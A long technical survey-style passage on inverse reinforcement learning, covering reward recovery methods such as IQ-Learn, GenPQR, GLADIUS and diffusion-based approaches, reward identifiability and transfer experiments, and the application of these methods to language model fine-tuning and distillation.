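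With a finite list of actions, V is a simple sum and IQ-Learn needs no separate policy. When actions are continuous, the sum becomes an integral that is impractical to compute, so the method uses soft actor-critic to train a policy alongside the Q-network. This brings back the alternation, but the policy is trained only to match a target that the Q-network fully determines.

With one demonstration, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on Humanoid, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On HalfCheetah it scored 5,077, nearly as high as the expert. Part of its lead over GAIL came from the implementation, since in later tests by Zeng and colleagues, GAIL did far better on Humanoid and IQ-Learn did worse on HalfCheetah. IQ-Learn also works from images. With 20 demonstrations per game, it matched the expert on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout.

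The main objection is that the implied reward depends on the dynamics, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an action has a soft Q-value of 5 and leads to a state with a value of 4. With γ = 0.9, the implied reward is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. If the environment changes so that the action leads to a state worth only 2, the same Q-value implies a reward of 5 − 1.8 = 3.2, which is higher even though the outcome is worse. Garg and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward network to the trained Q-function. That would keep the reward at 1.4, but it would still contain any shaping terms from the original dynamics.

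Two earlier methods also used no reward network. SQIL assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's steps and 0 to the learner's, then runs ordinary soft Q-learning, so it never infers what the expert wants. ValueDICE matches occupancy measures from recorded data, but still trains its policy and Q-function against each other. Kang cites Li and colleagues, who attribute ValueDICE's gains over a strong behavioural cloning baseline entirely to network architecture and regularisation.

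### Classify first, then evaluate

Behaviour cloning estimates log π(a|s), so one can clone the expert first and recover the reward afterwards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) begins by training a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state. The logarithm of the classifier's output is a valid reward, with V = 0 everywhere, as in the first row of the table. The method then converts this reward into the one that satisfies a chosen rule.

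The rule has the form "in state s, the average reward under the action probabilities μ is g(s)". If μ always picks waiting and g is zero, waiting is worth zero. If μ is uniform, the rewards in each state average zero. The method, called GenPQR, then solves

Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ · (expected μ-average of Q in the next state)

and returns

reward(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (μ-average of Q in s) + g(s)

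This Q is an ordinary value function for the fixed policy μ, so it is not the expert's soft Q-function. In the coffee robot example, if waiting has zero reward, Q is −16.09 for waiting and −14.71 for pouring, and the difference is the reward for pouring, 1.386.

When the dynamics are unknown, GenPQR solves the equation by regression. It starts with Q = 0, computes the right-hand side for every recorded step, fits a network to the results, and repeats. Each repetition multiplies the remaining error by about γ, as in soft value iteration. The policy estimate stays fixed while the regression targets change.

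The conversion is unnecessary for comparing policies if the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. The paper proves that the raw log-probabilities then rank any two policies correctly and give the right difference in value between them. The conversion matters when the dynamics or the discount factor change. Suppose someone gives the coffee robot a button that ends the session with a reward of zero. With the rewards from the first row of the table, the soft-optimal robot presses it about once in six minutes. If waiting is worth zero, the robot presses it about once in ten million minutes.

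In a synthetic environment with deterministic dynamics, GenPQR had a lower mean squared error than DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns its Q-function only from steps in which the expert took one reference action. With 200 trajectories and an expert that rarely took the reference action, GenPQR's error was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60. With 2,500 trajectories and an expert that took it often, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. The gap widened as the number of actions grew, and with 40 actions DeepPQR's error was above 4 while GenPQR's was below 0.5.

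The first of these tests took its policy estimate from AIRL, which alternates between a reward and a policy. It therefore compares ways of extracting a reward from a given policy, and does not test whether a plain classifier is good enough. Another test, with 20 actions, estimated the policy by behaviour cloning. GenPQR's error there was 0.443 when it relied on the reference action, and 0.210 when it instead used average outcomes measured in a second dataset of 5,000 trajectories.

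### An anchor action from econometrics

Economists who estimate dynamic discrete choice models usually fix the ambiguity with an *anchor action*, an action in each state whose reward they already know. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, turned this into a training loss for a neural Q-function. It adds two terms:

- the negative log-probability that the network gives to the expert's action, averaged over all steps;
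- the squared error of the soft Bellman equation, counted only when the expert took the anchor action.

The likelihood term determines the differences between actions in the same state, and the Bellman term determines the level of each state.

The Bellman term needs the *expected* value of the next state, but each recorded step shows only one outcome. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10 with equal probability. At γ = 0.95, even the correct Q-function has an average squared error of 22.6 because the outcomes vary. Minimising this error would push the two values together, although they should differ. Kang and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the average value of the next state, and subtract its squared error from the Bellman error. The reward is then Q minus γ times this prediction. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates between training the two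 networks, but the second is trained by regression and does not choose actions.

They prove convergence to a global optimum under the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*:

½·‖gradient‖² ≥ c · (loss − lowest possible loss)

for some positive c. Wherever the gradient is zero, the loss must then be as low as possible, even if it is not convex. The two-layer network u·v from earlier violates the condition at u = v = 0. Under the theorem's conditions, halving the error that comes from limited data takes four times as much data, and halving the error from limited training takes up to 16 times as many updates.

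The proof establishes the condition by assuming that training can adjust the network's output at each recorded state independently. Very wide, smooth networks satisfy this assumption if their weights stay close to their starting values, the same restriction as in Zhang and colleagues' proof for joint training. The network also needs at least as many parameters as there are outputs to adjust. The theorem therefore does not cover the largest experiment, in which a network with two hidden layers of ten units had roughly a thousand parameters and the training data contained 80,000 states.

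The experiments used a classic economic problem in which a manager decides when to replace a bus engine. Keeping an engine costs 1 per unit of mileage, and replacing it costs 5 and resets the mileage. Replacement is the usual anchor action. The table shows the average percentage error in the learned reward. The last column shows the error when the researchers added 100 random variables that don't affect the reward.

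| Method | 50 buses | 1,000 buses | 1,000 buses, irrelevant variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested solution, given the dynamics and a linear reward | 3.62 | 0.71 | – |
| GLADIUS | 3.44 | 0.52 | 11.35 |
| SAmQ, which groups similar states | 4.92 | 1.55 | – |
| IQ-Learn | 114.13 | 112.98 | 321.1 |

The comparison with IQ-Learn is weak evidence about behaviour. GLADIUS is given the anchor's true reward and IQ-Learn is not, so IQ-Learn's reward estimates can be off by over 100% and still imply the right policy. Kang and colleagues say that IQ-Learn does not guarantee the Bellman equation. Kang's lecture note states more precisely that IQ-Learn's Q-function satisfies the equation for its own implied reward, which need not be the true one.

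If the aim is only to copy the expert, the Bellman term adds difficulty without any benefit, and Kang and colleagues recommend behavioral cloning instead. GLADIUS and cloning performed similarly on their three control tasks. On Lunar Lander with one demonstration, for example, GLADIUS reached 107% of the expert's score and cloning 103%, with standard deviations above 10 points.

### Reading slopes from a diffusion policy

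With continuous actions, the expert's preferences also appear in how the probability changes as the action varies. V(s) is the same for every action in a state, so the slope of log π with respect to the action equals the slope of Q. If the expert's torque is normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25, for instance, the slope of log π at 1.5 is (2 − 1.5)/0.25 = 2. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) obtains these slopes from a *diffusion policy*, which turns random noise into an action in many small steps. The policy is trained to predict the noise added to the expert's actions, and its predictions indicate the direction of more probable actions.

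The method first trains the diffusion policy on the demonstrations, and then recovers the reward in three stages, each of which runs once:

1. Train a Q-network whose slopes match those of the diffusion policy, and which rates expert actions higher than slightly altered ones. Then fit a network for V.
2. Learn an offset for each state, because slopes leave the level of Q undetermined. The offset keeps the squared implied rewards small and sets the value of final states to zero. Then fit V again.
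3. Compute the implied reward, Q(s, a) − γ·V(next state), for each recorded step, and train a reward network to reproduce it.

One approximation in the first stage is that Chen and colleagues train a single Q-network on slopes from all noise levels. At each level, the diffusion policy learns the slopes of the expert's distribution after that noise has blurred it. If the noise adds 1 to the variance in the torque example, the slope at 1.5 is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 instead of 2. The Q-network is therefore probably flatter than the expert's true Q-function.

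They tested the method on three mazes, a simulated kitchen with four subtasks, a robot hand that turns a pen, and Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. The eight baselines included DRAIL and DIFO, which use diffusion models in an adversarial discriminator, and CLARE, which learns from recorded data alone. In the mazes and the kitchen, they trained a new policy on the recovered reward, and it performed best or nearly best in most settings. The next table gives the correlation between learned and true rewards, averaged over the six tasks, and the running time for three of them. Pearson's correlation measures linear agreement, and Spearman's compares only the rankings.

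| Method | Pearson | Spearman | Hours, small maze | Hours, kitchen | Hours, pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free method | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 1.87 | 1.71 |
| Maximum likelihood, joint training | 0.69 | 0.72 | 9.76 | 18.42 | 18.52 |
| DIFO | 0.68 | 0.76 | 2.47 | 7.40 | 10.83 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 | 1.38 | 9.55 | 4.83 |
| ValueDICE | 0.64 | 0.71 | 4.66 | 5.91 | 4.71 |
| DRAIL | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.70 | 3.33 | 7.50 |
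| CLARE | 0.54 | 0.66 | 5.86 | 7.80 | 3.79 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 | 6.88 | 13.72 | 14.88 |
| Maximum likelihood, recorded data only | 0.47 | 0.54 | 3.09 | 6.83 | 6.53 |

The loop-free method had the highest Pearson correlation on five of the six tasks. On Push-T, DIFO reached 0.83 and the loop-free method 0.72. IQ-Learn's correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.65, far below the 0.99 that Garg and colleagues reported on Hopper, so a high correlation on one task does not reliably predict a high correlation on others.

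Chen and colleagues claim a two- to threefold speed-up. The fastest baseline on each task took 1.7 to 3.2 times as long as their method if the time to train the diffusion policy is counted, and 2.1 to 4.9 times as long if a diffusion policy is already available. But they compared the methods after each had processed the same amount of data, not when each had reached the same quality of reward. Anyone who wants a policy optimised for the recovered reward must also train it afterwards, whereas joint training produces one along the way.

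### What the demonstrations have to supply

These methods assume that the expert's inconsistencies reflect differences in reward. If the expert waits in 20% of the minutes, the recovered reward for pouring is 1.39 higher than for waiting. If it waits in 5% of them, the difference is 2.94. But if some of the waits happened because the phone rang, the recovered difference is too small. Joint training under the maximum entropy model makes the same assumption, but a restricted reward network can average out some of this noise across states. GenPQR computes the reward from the classifier's predictions, so errors in those predictions carry over to the reward.

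Very consistent experts are also a problem. If an expert takes some action once in 10,000 steps and the classifier estimates once in 1,000, the log-probability is off by 2.3, although the policy hardly changes. GenPQR's error bound therefore grows as the rarest action becomes rarer. Choices alone also can't determine the size of the rewards, because an expert with rewards twice as large and twice as much randomness behaves identically.

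The data must also cover the right states. In the bus data, 7,994 of the decisions to keep an engine were at mileage 1, one was at mileage 8, and none were at 9 or 10. At mileage 10 the true reward is −10, and GLADIUS estimated −9.36. The nested method, which used the correct linear form of the reward, estimated −10.12. GLADIUS scored better overall only because the test weighted states by how often the expert visits them.

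The data must cover the states that the anchor action leads to, because the calculation follows that action from state to state. Replacing the engine always leads back to mileage 1, where data are plentiful. If "keep the engine" were the anchor, the calculation would run through to mileage 20, far beyond the data. Many robot tasks also have no action with a known reward. The loop-free method uses a preference for small rewards instead, and results on the tested tasks got worse when Chen and colleagues removed the offset. On another task, though, the true rewards may not be the smallest ones that fit. The method also needs recorded data from a second, reference policy, and it recovers worse rewards with only half or a quarter as many demonstrations.

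### Why practice still helps

When the only data are medical records or old maintenance logs, the learner cannot practise, so it has to learn from the recordings alone. A robot usually can practise, and its mistakes then become training data for the reward. Suppose no demonstration shows the robot gripping the cup too high, and the reward network happens to give that state a high reward. If the policy is trained after the reward is fixed, it will seek out that state. In joint training, the policy starts visiting the state too, but the next update lowers the reward there.

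IQ-Learn's results on the walking robots and Atari games came from its online version, in which half of each training batch comes from the learner's own experience. Garg and colleagues tested the version without interaction only on three simple control tasks. The two maximum likelihood rows in the last table also suggest that interaction helps, with an average Pearson correlation of 0.69 with interaction and 0.47 without it. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interaction, because the second method also learns a dynamics model and adds a penalty for leaving the data. The loop-free method did better than both, even though it used no interaction during reward learning.

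The almond-pouring experiment is still the clearest evidence for learning the cost while the robot practices. Guided cost learning did far better when it kept updating the cost during practice than when the robot trained on a cost fixed in advance.

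## Is the learned cost useful apart from the policy trained with it?

The pouring robot did much worse when it trained a new policy on a finished cost than it had during joint training. A good jointly trained policy is therefore no proof of a good cost. Researchers use three different tests, and papers often blur them:

- In an *imitation* test, they score the policy that learned alongside the cost.
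- For *re-optimisation*, they freeze the cost, train a new policy on it from scratch in the same environment, and score that policy by the true reward.
- For *transfer*, they do the same after changing the dynamics or the layout.

Chen and colleagues present PIRO's main results as evidence of "reward recovery", but the scores are the returns of the policies trained jointly with the reward. For their transfer test, a lunar lander in wind, they show pictures of landings, including some failures, but give no scores. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that some rewards learned from human preferences could not be used to train a new policy from scratch. How badly they failed depended on the design of the reward model and the mix of trajectories in the data.

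### Different rewards, same behaviour

Part of the problem would remain even with unlimited data. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that the shaping described earlier never changes which policy is best. It attaches a number Φ(s), called a *potential*, to each state and replaces the reward by

reward + γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

They also proved that any other change, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a different policy best in some environment.

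Fu and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong that also works for the coffee robot. The robot starts in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a dining room, where guests want coffee, and the right door leads to a bedroom, where someone is asleep. From either room the robot returns to the hall and chooses again. The true reward for each step depends on where the step starts: 1 in the dining room, −1 in the bedroom and 0 in the hall. Rewards are not discounted. Let the potential also be 1 in the dining room, −1 in the bedroom and 0 in the hall.

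| Step | True reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, left door, to dining room | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Hall, right door, to bedroom | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Dining room to hall | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bedroom to hall | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A round trip is worth 1 through the left door and −1 through the right door under both rewards, so no demonstration in this house can distinguish the two rewards. But a network whose only inputs are the current state and action will learn to reward going through the left door. If the owners swap the two rooms, a robot trained on this reward will still go left and wake the sleeper on every trip.

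Shaping does no harm if the network also takes the next state as input. It then outputs −1 for a step from the hall to the bedroom, whichever door the robot used, so the robot in the rearranged house goes right.

### What demonstrations can identify

As before, the rewards that explain the expert's policy π under the maximum entropy model have the form

reward(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·(expected V of the next state)

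with an undetermined V for each state. Now suppose a second expert has the same reward but different dynamics or a different discount factor. Its policy gives a second formula of this kind, with its own V, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action. With 16 states and four actions, that makes 64 equations for 32 unknowns.

If enough of the equations are independent, they determine the reward up to a constant. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change behaviour in a task that never ends. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that two distinct discount factors or "sufficiently different environments" can determine the reward up to this constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts and gives an exact condition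 for two experts who differ only in their discount factor.

An expert with a different discount factor helps because potentials cancel only for the discount factor that produced them. Suppose shaping with γ = 0.9 gives some state a potential of 10. For an expert with γ = 0.5, entering that state would add an extra reward of (0.9 − 0.5)·10 = 4, and this expert's behaviour would show that the extra reward is not part of the true reward.

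The two houses show why the environments must be *sufficiently* different. Demonstrations from the rearranged house rule out a reward for using the left door, because the expert now goes right, but they don't rule out a reward that is 5 higher in the hall and 5 lower in both rooms. In both houses, every step in a room comes with a step in the hall, so the two changes cancel. If someone later lets the robot wait, however, it will stand in the hall and collect 5 per step.

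*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward that leave the best policy unchanged, and uses them to explain why combining tasks reduces ambiguity about the reward. However, most robot experiments in this literature use demonstrations from a single environment, so researchers must resolve the ambiguity with an assumption.

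### Restricting the reward to states

The usual assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues proved that AIRL's reward term g(s) then equals the true reward up to a constant if

- the true reward also depends only on the state;
- the dynamics are deterministic;
- training reaches the optimum;
- all states are *linked*.

Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state. Two rewards that explain the same policy can differ only by γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ is a potential function. If both rewards depend only on the current state, this difference must be the same for every possible next state, so all states reachable in one step from the same state have the same potential. Linked states therefore have the same potential, and if all states are linked, the two rewards differ only by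 a constant.

The house doesn't meet the condition. The two rooms are linked because the hall leads to both, but the hall isn't linked to either room, which is why the 5 units could move between the hall and the rooms. If the robot can also wait during the demonstrations, the hall leads to itself as well as to both rooms, so all three are linked.

Fu and colleagues also state a version that does not require deterministic dynamics, but that version is wrong. Suppose every action sends the robot to a random one of the three places. All the states are linked, but the robot's choices have no effect, so the expert acts at random whatever the reward is. The proof fails because, with random dynamics, only the *expected* potential has to be the same for every action. They also state a theorem that only a state-only reward can be safe under all dynamics. This is true for rewards that take the state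 and the action as inputs, but by the theorem of Ng and colleagues, a shaped reward that also takes the next state is a counterexample. Cao and colleagues later gave general necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering rewards that do not depend on the action.

In practice, the most restrictive requirement is that the true reward depend only on the state. Goals such as saving a robot's battery or avoiding jerky movements depend on its actions, and a state-only reward can express them only indirectly. This may be why restricting the reward to states halved AIRL's imitation score on HalfCheetah.

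### Transfer to a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested whether a learned reward still works when the transition probabilities change, using small random problems with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy retrained on it under the new transitions was optimal. The version that also took actions as input recovered the advantage instead, and a policy retrained on that did little better than random.

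They then ran two larger tests. In one, a point has to reach a goal in a maze where the way round the wall moves from the left in training to the right in the test. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learns to run, and the researchers then shrink and disable its two front legs. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Method | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator on whole trajectories, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
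| AIRL, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL's policy, used unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that appears in no demonstration. None of the other learned rewards or policies got it to move forwards. Training on the state-only reward scored nearly as well as training on the true reward in the maze, but only 41% as well on the ant. In these continuous tasks, the reward term g was linear and only the shaping term was a neural network, so the best-known evidence that jointly learned rewards transfer is not evidence about neural rewards.

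Zeng and colleagues repeated the ant test with their maximum likelihood method and a single demonstration from the normal ant. In one setting, they transferred the reward and trained a new policy on it. In the other, they transferred only the demonstration and ran the full joint training on the disabled ant.

| Method | Reward transferred | Demonstration transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, state only | 187.69 | 221.51 |
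| f-IRL | 156.45 | 188.85 |
| AIRL | 130.3 | −5.39 |
| IQ-Learn | −1.04 | −11.78 |
| True reward | 320.15 | 320.15 |

The maximum likelihood reward reached 59% of the score for the true reward, and f-IRL reached 49%. IQ-Learn's failure is unsurprising, since its implied reward depends on the old dynamics. Zeng and colleagues probably copied the AIRL score of 130.3 from Fu and colleagues, who report the same number, rather than rerunning the test. Ni and colleagues also list 130.3 for AIRL, with 141.1 for their own f-IRL and 145.5 for the plain maximum entropy gradient with a neural reward. Their GAIL score of −29.9 is Fu and colleagues' result for the maze, not the ant.

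With both maximum likelihood and f-IRL, transferring the demonstration worked better than transferring the reward, by more than 30 points. It also worked better on the almond-pouring robot, though that gap could be partly due to chance.

Few environments recur across papers. The main one is the disabled ant, which suits state-only rewards because its goal, moving forwards, can be defined almost completely in terms of the state.

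### Re-optimisation from scratch

Re-optimisation looks easier than transfer, because only the policy's random starting point changes. Ni and colleagues trained new policies on f-IRL's rewards, and these reached between 0.82 and 1.02 of the expert's return on four walking and running tasks, about the same as the jointly trained policies. On Ant, the new policy trained on the plain maximum entropy reward did better than the jointly trained one, at 0.79 against 0.54. They tested AIRL's reward only on HalfCheetah, because joint training had already failed on the other tasks, and the new policy scored −0.03.

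Diwan and colleagues ran all three tests on AIRL and on a version of their trust-region method, TRIRL, whose reward is linear in learned features. They used new random seeds for the re-optimised policies and report each score with its spread across seeds.

| Task | Method | Imitation | Re-optimisation | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | TRIRL | 1.03 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.001 |
| | AIRL | 0.45 ± 0.12 | 0.35 ± 0.07 | 0.06 ± 0.64 |
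| Ant | TRIRL | 0.91 ± 0.17 | 0.63 ± 0.09 | 0.89 ± 0.12 |
| | AIRL | 0.59 ± 0.25 | 0.10 ± 0.13 | 0.42 ± 0.25 |
| HalfCheetah | TRIRL | 0.83 ± 0.19 | 0.70 ± 0.24 | 0.63 ± 0.29 (wind), 0.30 ± 0.13 (Mars gravity) |
| | AIRL | 0.39 ± 0.14 | 0.08 ± 0.28 | 0.16 ± 0.25 (wind), −0.10 ± 0.06 (Mars gravity) |
| Hopper | TRIRL | 0.49 ± 0.16 | 0.36 ± 0.13 | – |
| | AIRL | 0.68 ± 0.11 | 0.12 ± 0.11 | – |

On Hopper, AIRL imitates better than TRIRL, but its reward is much worse at training a new policy, so the two tests need separate columns. TRIRL also scores lower when a new policy is trained on its reward. On Ant, its score drops from 0.91 to 0.63, even though the body and task are unchanged. The spreads are large, and Diwan and colleagues report that only a fraction of the baselines' seeds reached any meaningful performance, so one successful retraining run is weak evidence that a reward can reliably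 train new policies.

Both methods score higher on the disabled ant than when they retrain on the normal one, probably because a score of 1 represents a lower return on the disabled ant. If so, the last two columns are not directly comparable.

NEAR, which fixes its reward before any policy training, has no separate re-optimisation score. It reached 0.46 on Ant and 0.09 on HalfCheetah, so a fixed reward isn't necessarily a good one.

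In an application to Arctic shipping routes, the learned reward was more useful than the policy trained with it. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) compares AIRL with PEMIRL, a related method that adds a hidden variable for context. New agents trained on either method's frozen reward reached destinations outside the training set in about 59% of episodes. The policy trained jointly with PEMIRL's reward reached them in only 4.2%, compared with 8.9% for a policy that moved at random. Agents trained on GAIL's frozen discriminator did just as well as those trained on the two rewards, at 61.7 ± 10.6%. In theory, such a discriminator becomes uninformative once the learner matches the expert exactly, but in practice training may stop well short of that. Another implementation in the comparison explained the recorded routes best, but the success rate of agents trained on its frozen reward varied widely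 across seeds (35 ± 24%).

### Why the cost is often accurate only locally

The gradient of a jointly trained cost comes from the states in the demonstrations and the states that the current policy visits. Early in training, the coffee robot waves the cup about upside down, and the updates raise the cost of doing so. The policy soon stops, and upside-down cups disappear from the training data. Later updates concern small differences, such as a tilt of two degrees versus three. These updates change parameters that also determine the cost of an upside-down cup, so that cost can drift with no data to correct it.

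The drift doesn't harm the current policy, which doesn't visit those states. But a new policy with random parameters starts by waving the cup about. It needs a cost that guides it from there to the expert's behaviour, but the final cost only has to separate good pouring from nearly good pouring. Fu and colleagues describe this effect in an appendix. To reduce it, they train the discriminator on samples from the last 20 iterations instead of only the latest. A replay buffer that keeps all samples extends this to every earlier iteration.

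Optimisation makes the remaining errors worse, because training moves the policy towards high rewards whether or not they are correct. Suppose a network's errors in 10,000 unvisited states are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The largest is likely to be nearly 4. A policy trained on the frozen cost will head for that state if it can reach it, so the average error is a poor predictor of the result.

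The same thing can happen without inverse reinforcement learning, because even perfect reward labels on an expert's data do not determine the reward outside that data. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a network trained directly on the true reward, using an expert's movements through a small grid world. The agent earned 1 for reaching and covering a goal block. The network's output closely matched the true reward on these movements. In a second grid world with the same rule, the network output roughly zero when the agent reached a goal, and it would have rewarded the agent for going to an object that destroyed the goal.

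Whether a learned reward works for a new policy also depends on how long that policy trains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that corrects a faulty reward during policy training. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than were used during the correction. The researchers recommend retraining for the same number of steps, so that training stops before the policy learns to exploit the remaining errors in the reward.

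### Measuring a reward without the policy

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers also compare learned and true rewards directly. Correlation is a common measure, but it can be low for a useful reward and high for a flawed one. In the house with two doors, the true rewards for the four steps are 0, 0, 1 and −1, and the shaped ones are 1, −1, 0 and 0. If each step counts equally, their correlation is zero, although both rewards produce the same best policy. A learned reward can also correlate almost perfectly with the true one on the test samples and still contain one large error that a policy will learn to exploit.

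Besides reporting correlations for their loop-free method, Chen and colleagues tested whether each learned reward could separate good trajectories from bad ones in the block-pushing and pen-turning tasks. The results of this test do not always agree with the correlations. On the block-pushing task, the reward learned by the maximum likelihood method restricted to recorded data had a correlation of 0.45 with the true reward but classified only 42.7% of trajectories correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Small errors that hardly affect single steps can add up over a trajectory.

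*IR$^3$* (2026), which reconstructs the rewards behind language models, uses a retraining test as well as correlations. It argues that a reconstructed reward can match the original on average but still be wrong where it most influences the policy.

### Is the policy or the cost the product?

Finn and colleagues held that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. The transfer results support this view more than one might expect. On the disabled ant, rerunning joint training gave better results than reusing the old reward, though this requires that the demonstrations are still available and that the robot can practise in the new environment. During joint training, the cost only has to be right near the current policy, and training corrects any error that the policy exploits.

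Ni and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both consider a reusable reward the main goal. Zeng and colleagues mention healthcare and driving, where the learner's dynamics may differ from the expert's and copying the expert's policy can work badly. They also want to predict what an expert would do under conditions that nobody has recorded, and rerunning joint training can't provide that prediction if no one can practise under those conditions. The shipping results add a simpler reason to keep the cost, since the policy may be the part that failed.

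This second view requires more of the cost, and there is less evidence for it. That evidence comes from a few simulated bodies and mazes, mostly with state-only or linear rewards. It is sensible for someone who can retrain to keep both the demonstrations and the cost, and to test the cost on several new policies before relying on it.

An imperfect learned reward can also guide an agent on a task that has its own reward. Ni and colleagues used the learned reward as a potential to shape the task's reward. A theorem by Ng and colleagues guarantees that this shaping cannot change the best policy, however wrong the learned reward is. In a simulated room with a hard-to-reach goal and distracting rewards along the way, the agent did poorly without shaping and did well across a wider range of settings with it.

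## Does joint learning work for language models?

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. A demonstration is an answer written by a person or a stronger language model. Each action appends its token to the text, so the dynamics are known and deterministic. The trajectory form of the maximum entropy model is therefore exact, and practice requires only the computing time to generate text.

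Any given text also has only one possible history, so without discounting, two token-level rewards that give every complete answer the same total can differ only by shaping. Demonstrations can't determine how the reward is divided among tokens, and most methods give the complete answer a single score.

### What a reward could add to fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in a demonstration, given the tokens before it. This is behaviour cloning, so if the language model makes an early mistake, it has to continue from text that appears in no demonstration.

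Demonstrations may also leave out the reasoning. If the data contain only "17 × 24 = 408", fine-tuning trains the language model to produce 408 directly, although working out 340 + 68 first would be easier. In principle, one could maximise the total probability of the answer over every possible chain of reasoning, but Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) point out in *Escaping the Verifier* that there are far too many chains to sum over. With a reward for answers, the model can write its own reasoning and learn from the answer's score.

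Most of these methods replace the entropy bonus with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, usually the language model before this stage of training. With β as the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

p(answer) = (reference probability) · exp(reward/β) / Z

This is the formula from relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with the reference model as the baseline. The gradient is again the expert's average minus the policy's average, now divided by β.

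### First attempts in 2024

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, applied the two-level maximum likelihood problem of Zeng and colleagues to text. Their algorithm, RFT, repeats three steps:

1. Pair each demonstrated answer with one that the language model generates for the same prompt.
2. Take K gradient steps that raise the reward of the demonstrated answers and lower the reward of the generated ones.
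3. Train the language model on the new reward.

They illustrate the benefit with three possible answers that are equally likely under the reference model, only one of which appears in the data. Fine-tuning pushes that answer's probability to 1. If rewards must lie between 0 and R, their method stops at exp(R/β)/(2 + exp(R/β)), which is 79% for R/β = 2. But without the limit on rewards, the reward of the demonstrated answer would grow forever and the result would be the same as with fine-tuning.

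The test used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a reward model with 1 billion. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the 10,000 best answers from a dialogue dataset as demonstrations and later graded the results. RFT scored higher than fine-tuning on the same answers. To save time, however, Li and colleagues ran only one round, training the reward model on all the data and then training the policy, so the two were not trained jointly. Their convergence bound contains a 1/T term, where T is the number of rounds, so it guarantees very little at T = 1.

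IRFT, a version that needs less compute, has no reward network and computes the reward from the policy's own probabilities. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 59.48% to 61.03%. SPIN, an earlier method that IRFT includes as a special case, reached 61.02% with the same number of passes over the data.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared fine-tuning with GAIL and a version of IQ-Learn on models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their version of IQ-Learn minimises

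−log π(token) + λ · (implied reward)²

averaged over the demonstrations, so λ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning. It needs no generated text, and an update took between 4% and 44% longer than a fine-tuning update, depending on the size of the model. On maths problems, summaries and translations, it brought small gains in quality and more varied answers. GAIL worked on one family of models only when it started from a fine-tuned checkpoint, and on another, PaLM 2, it was very hard to stabilise.

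Adding generated text to IQ-Learn's training data made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that learning from its own attempts helps a language model less than a robot because the model cannot delete a wrong token and return to the expert's path. The learned rewards had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of summary quality, but only 0.17 with correctness on the maths problems.

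### A discriminator for distillation

*Distillation* trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Companies often sell access to a teacher's answers but not to its token probabilities. Developers then usually fine-tune the student on the answers, an approach *SODA* (2026) describes as simple, stable and widely adopted.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, instead train a discriminator together with the student. It starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives a whole answer one score, and its loss is

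−log sigmoid(score of the teacher's answer − score of the student's answer)

The student learns from these scores by *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which most of the methods below also use. GRPO generates several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the above-average answers more likely.

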